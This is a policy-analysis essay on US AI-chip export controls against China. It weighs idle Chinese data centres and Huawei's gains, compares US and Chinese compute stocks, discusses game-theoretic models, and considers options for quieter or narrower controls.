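At 120,000 yuan each, 100,000 extra Ascend chips would bring Huawei 12 billion yuan, or about $1.6 billion, even if the chips were never used. *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry*, from Dossier, a commentator's newsletter hostile to the controls, puts Huawei's AI chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and its expected revenue for 2026 at $12 billion. If those figures are right, the extra orders would equal about a fifth of the 2025 total.

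Some evidence suggests restrictions can lead firms to innovate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. They compared affected Chinese firms with firms that dealt in goods the rule narrowly excluded. The affected firms raised research spending by 49.1 per cent and patenting by 41.3 per cent. Patents rose by 65.1 per cent in related technologies and by 41.6 per cent in other areas, so the firms were doing more than replacing the restricted goods.

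That result is more favourable to the critics than either of the Entity List studies, one of which found extra spending that produced little and the other no extra spending. But it comes from firms that had lost imports, whereas the waste claim concerns a supplier that gains customers. Probably few goods under the 2007 rule were as hard to replace as the machines that make advanced chips.

Huawei also learns more from some customers than from others. According to Blablová and Rahman, it has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to move their training code from Nvidia's software to Huawei's, which developers often describe as unstable and badly documented. Baidu's engineers find faults that Huawei can fix. Huawei earns revenue from a county data centre that keeps its servers switched off, but learns hardly anything about such faults.

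A wasteful state purchase looks much better if the buyer later makes fuller use of the chips. Suppose it uses them at a rate of 0.2 for two years and 0.6 for three more. The average is 0.44, which moves the balance point from 0.33 to 0.73. If a chip's value falls by 30 per cent a year, the early years of low use count for more. The weighted average is then 0.35 and the balance point about 0.59, still well above 0.33.

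The formula gives no extra weight to military use or surveillance. It counts an hour of password cracking for the Cyberspace Force the same as an hour of video recommendations, which an American official would not do. On ChinaTalk, McGuire named military logistics, cyber operations and autonomous weapons as the main uses of AI in war, and said that large numbers of drones would need a lot of inference. Small, scattered centres can do inference, so hardware that is nearly useless for training a frontier model could still matter in a war. An analyst could give such uses a higher weight in Us, but the choice of weight would largely decide the result.

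A city that spends 12 billion yuan on idle chips has less for schools and hospitals. That loss to its residents belongs in any assessment that counts Chinese welfare. It hardly matters to the US aims behind the controls, unless the money would otherwise have gone to a better chip factory.

*False confidence.* McGuire suspects that officials give Xi an overly optimistic picture of China's chip industry, and thinks this misperception helps the United States. Idle data centres could add to the misperception, since they raise official capacity figures as much as busy ones do. A leader who believed those figures might reject Nvidia chips that the country needed. This is a guess about what Xi's advisers tell him, and McGuire himself thinks bargaining is the more likely reason Beijing refused the H20.

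### The effect beside the US–China gap

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, not counting smuggled chips or those that Chinese firms rent abroad. The gap in computing power is wider than three to one because American chips are better on average. The same study estimated that five US developers (OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI) held the equivalent of 2.2 million H100s at the end of 2024. China's official figure for the whole country's AI capacity was about the same in June 2026, a year and a half later.

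The illustrative loss of 40,000 fully used chips equals the output of about 67,000 chips at 60 per cent use, which is about 1.5 per cent of China's 4.6 million chips and 0.7 per cent of the gap between the two countries. If the controls had prompted 100,000 extra purchases in each of three years, with full displacement, the loss would still be only about 4 per cent of China's stock. The loss in computing power would be smaller still, because the extra chips would mostly have been Ascends, and by Blablová and Rahman's figures an Ascend 910B does less than 40 per cent as much arithmetic as an H100.

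The chips that the controls withheld matter far more. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, that would exceed what China could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. At 60 per cent use, those chips would do the work of 1.8 million fully used ones, 45 times the loss in the illustration. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s it could have had, so the US controls no longer account for all of that difference, but they were the main obstacle from late 2022 until 2025.

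The limits on chipmaking tools may have an even larger effect. McGuire calculated for the council that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. McGuire also calculated that Huawei would make less than half of Nvidia's computing power in 2027 even if it raised its output a hundredfold. These forecasts are based on company roadmaps. Huawei could do better than its published plan, but it would have to do much better for a few billion yuan of city orders to decide the outcome.

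CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans, so national totals are the wrong measure. It thought China could already build clusters as large as the biggest US ones, which then had about 100,000 chips. If CSIS is right, waste could hurt China more than its share of the national total suggests. If state buyers scatter 100,000 good Nvidia chips among fifty cities, they may have used up enough chips for a whole frontier cluster. Scattering the same number of Ascends would hurt China much less, because few laboratories would have chosen them for a frontier training run.

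### The debate over the controls as a whole

McGuire's best argument, which he made to Mallaby, is that without the controls China would have scaled up massively, with large state subsidies and some of the biggest data centres in the world. If so, Q is negative, because the controls prevented more state purchases than they prompted. State buyers would also have had better chips with easier software, so they would probably have left fewer of them idle. China's record in electricity and high-speed rail makes an expansion of this size believable, and Gerard DiPippo of RAND, whom CSIS quotes, expects central and local governments to keep supporting high-tech industries even if growth stays weak. But McGuire is defending a policy he helped to make, and Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 suggests that by 2026 it no longer wanted American chips at any scale.

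Smith (2026), in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, separates controls on chipmaking machines from controls on finished AI chips, which critics often attack together. Smith says almost nobody in Washington wants to sell China advanced chipmaking machines, so the dispute is about the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that China already has enough compute because it can link many older chips together. Smith asks why Chinese firms would then need Nvidia at all. The same objection applies to the claim that idle data centres prove the controls don't constrain China. Chinese companies are paying three times the earlier price for an H200 server, which they probably wouldn't do if the empty centres in Gansu could do the work.

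In *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, Daniel Castro (2026) lists "an enormous amount of computing power, much of it unused" among the signs that China is coping. Castro heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank with corporate funders. His main argument, which is stronger, is that companies cannot build a billion-dollar business on a product that may vanish with the next rule change. Chinese firms have therefore turned to suppliers they can rely on, and each one that leaves Nvidia's software helps to pay for a rival to it. On this view, the waste is a temporary cost of changing suppliers, but the customers may be lost permanently.

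Brookings adds a reason to expect lasting harm outside China. Huawei has sold phones, network equipment and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If AI work is eventually split between such devices and data centres, countries that already have the devices may choose Huawei's data centre chips too, if they are nearly as good as Nvidia's. But Huawei cannot yet meet demand in China, so it has few chips to export.

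Castro and Brookings both make the better-known objection that the controls speed up Chinese chip development. If Huawei's gains count against the controls, they belong under that objection, and also counting them as a result of wasteful buying would count them twice.

How soon AI becomes decisive also matters. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* contrasts Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, with the technology writer Ben Thompson. Thompson doubts the restrictions will work if progress takes a decade or longer, since China could build its own supply by then. If Amodei is right, compute that sits idle now is a serious loss to China, and what Huawei learns will come too late to matter. In a fifteen-year contest, the idle chips would be obsolete long before the end, and Huawei's use of the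 revenue would matter more.

Mallaby supported the controls in 2022 but has since begun to doubt them. He thinks a lead of three to six months in AI models may matter less than how quickly a country adopts them. That would raise the value of China's scattered chips, since they are best suited to running finished models. McGuire replied that the controls have more effect as frontier models need more compute, and that no country could make up for a lag of 18 to 24 months by adopting AI faster.

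### Game-theoretic models

Yoon, Oh, Bae, Cheng and Jung published a game-theoretic model of export controls in *IEEE Transactions on Engineering Management* in 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the model as showing that very strict controls can backfire by speeding up innovation in the rival country, while very lenient ones allow constant evasion. In the model, the best controls fall in between, with carefully judged enforcement and costs that the regulated firms can bear.

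Ansari's summary mentions no state buyers, idle hardware or local officials. The backfire it describes comes from successful innovation, so the result supports the better-known objection to the controls, not the claim that they prompt wasteful state purchases.

A toy model, which is not Yoon and colleagues' own, shows how waste would change a result of this kind. Let x be the strictness of the controls, from 0 to 1. The controls withhold 100x units of compute from China and provoke it to create 125x² units of its own, so the strictest rules provoke the most. The US gain is

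100x − 125x²

The United States gains most, 20 units, when strictness, x, is 0.4. The gain disappears at 0.8, and at full strictness the United States is 25 units worse off. Suppose China wastes 40 per cent of its response, so that the harm to the United States falls to 75x². The best level of strictness then rises to 0.67, and full strictness leaves the United States 25 units better off. In a model where controls backfire because of the rival's response, waste in that response is therefore a reason for stricter controls.

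Inefficiency has a different role in *A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021), an unpublished paper that predates the October 2022 rule. In Park's model, when a government cuts off a key input, less productive firms find it worth entering the market. Unless almost all firms, old and new, comply with the sanction, it fails and helps foreign firms at the expense of domestic ones. This happens even though the newcomers are less productive, so critics of the controls don't have to assume that the firms that replace Nvidia are any good. But the newcomers are sellers that find customers, unlike a city with empty racks, which has bought hardware and can't find customers for it.

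*The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head* uses a Stackelberg model, in which the United States moves first and China responds, and reaches a result more favourable to Washington: the United States forces China into difficult trade-offs. None of these models can show how large the effects are in practice. Their results differ largely because they make different assumptions about the target's ability to respond, which is the point in dispute.

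### Quieter, steadier or narrower controls

If the controls worked partly as a signal that compute was a national priority, Washington could try to weaken that signal. Changing what officials say would have the least downside. Insulting remarks like Howard Lutnick's about the H20 did nothing to keep chips out of China, so avoiding such remarks would not make the controls less effective.

Keeping the rules themselves quiet is harder. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had to tell its investors and take a charge of more than $5 billion. Exporters, resellers and allied governments also need to know what the law forbids. And Beijing's first reaction, in October 2022, was fairly muted despite the publicity. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, recalled expecting retaliation then but seeing reports that Chinese officials thought they would manage. McGuire said the direct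 response began only in 2023, so a quieter launch would have had less of a reaction to prevent.

Blacklists may send a broader message than the chip rules do. Washington added about 10 Chinese companies a year to the Entity List from 2014 to 2018, 50 a year from 2019 to 2022, 154 in 2023 and 264 in 2024, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. Many were listed for helping Russia get round sanctions, but in CSIS's view the lists came to signal distrust of large parts of Chinese industry. Listing fewer companies would soften that message, but the unlisted firms could then buy goods and pass them on to others. McGuire prefers countrywide limits on a technology because listed firms can hide behind shell companies. Those limits don't name companies, but every Chinese official can see from them which technology Washington considers decisive.

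Stockpiling as insurance is worthwhile only if another cut-off seems likely enough, so buyers would hoard less if the government had a reputation for leaving its limits alone. Both sides of the debate have reason to want steadier rules. McGuire, who wants tight controls, calls the Trump administration's reversals incoherent, and Castro, who wants looser ones, blames uncertainty for driving Chinese firms to Huawei.

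But steady rules also leave mistakes in place. The first limits let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 for about a year, and CSIS estimates that it sold 790,000 of them, almost eight times the number of extra chips the state buys in the illustration. McGuire thinks the government's main failure was to close such gaps too slowly. However, each quick correction is a new public restriction, which gives buyers another reason to stockpile.

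In *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests a compromise, with clearer definitions and thresholds that adapt as the industry changes. A published schedule would make changes less of a shock, but buyers would rush to order before a limit was due to tighten. Tying the limit to the best Chinese chip would, as McGuire points out, reward American companies for exaggerating what Huawei can do. It would also make Beijing's subsidies more worthwhile, because a better Ascend would give China access to a better Nvidia chip.

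Narrower controls could weaken the signal most, but they would also give up the most. The Brookings proposal would allow sales of highly capable chips to China while holding back the very best. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) accepts a ban on sales to the Chinese military and calls cutting off the whole market "a cure worse than the disease". A military ban alone would be hard to enforce, since army units order a few chips at a time through resellers, and Washington could not trace a few hundred among a million that had entered China legally. The Brookings proposal would be easier to run, but it would give China more compute. For 3 million H200s, that gain is far larger than any plausible saving from less state waste.

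A narrower rule might also put less strain on alliances. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which Western countries limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Members distrusted and cheated one another even though conditions for cooperation were unusually good. In the best-known case, Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers. Washington's attempts to punish allied companies also caused political crises.

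A softer signal probably wouldn't change much in Beijing now. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a Chinese policy of paying for domestic chips while trying to obtain the best American ones. Relaxing the controls would help China obtain American chips without ending its support for domestic ones. A softer signal would have mattered more before 2018, when Chinese officials still regarded domestic chips as an industrial goal and not a matter of national security.

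If Washington narrows the controls, it matters which part it keeps. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that denying China chips strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement, which would end Washington's ability to govern AI through its control of hardware. Selling China more chips while withholding chipmaking tools and memory would weaken that incentive and keep China's factories from expanding much in response to state orders. Selling tools and memory while withholding chips would instead give Chinese buyers a strong reason to order Huawei's Ascend chips and enable Huawei to make them.
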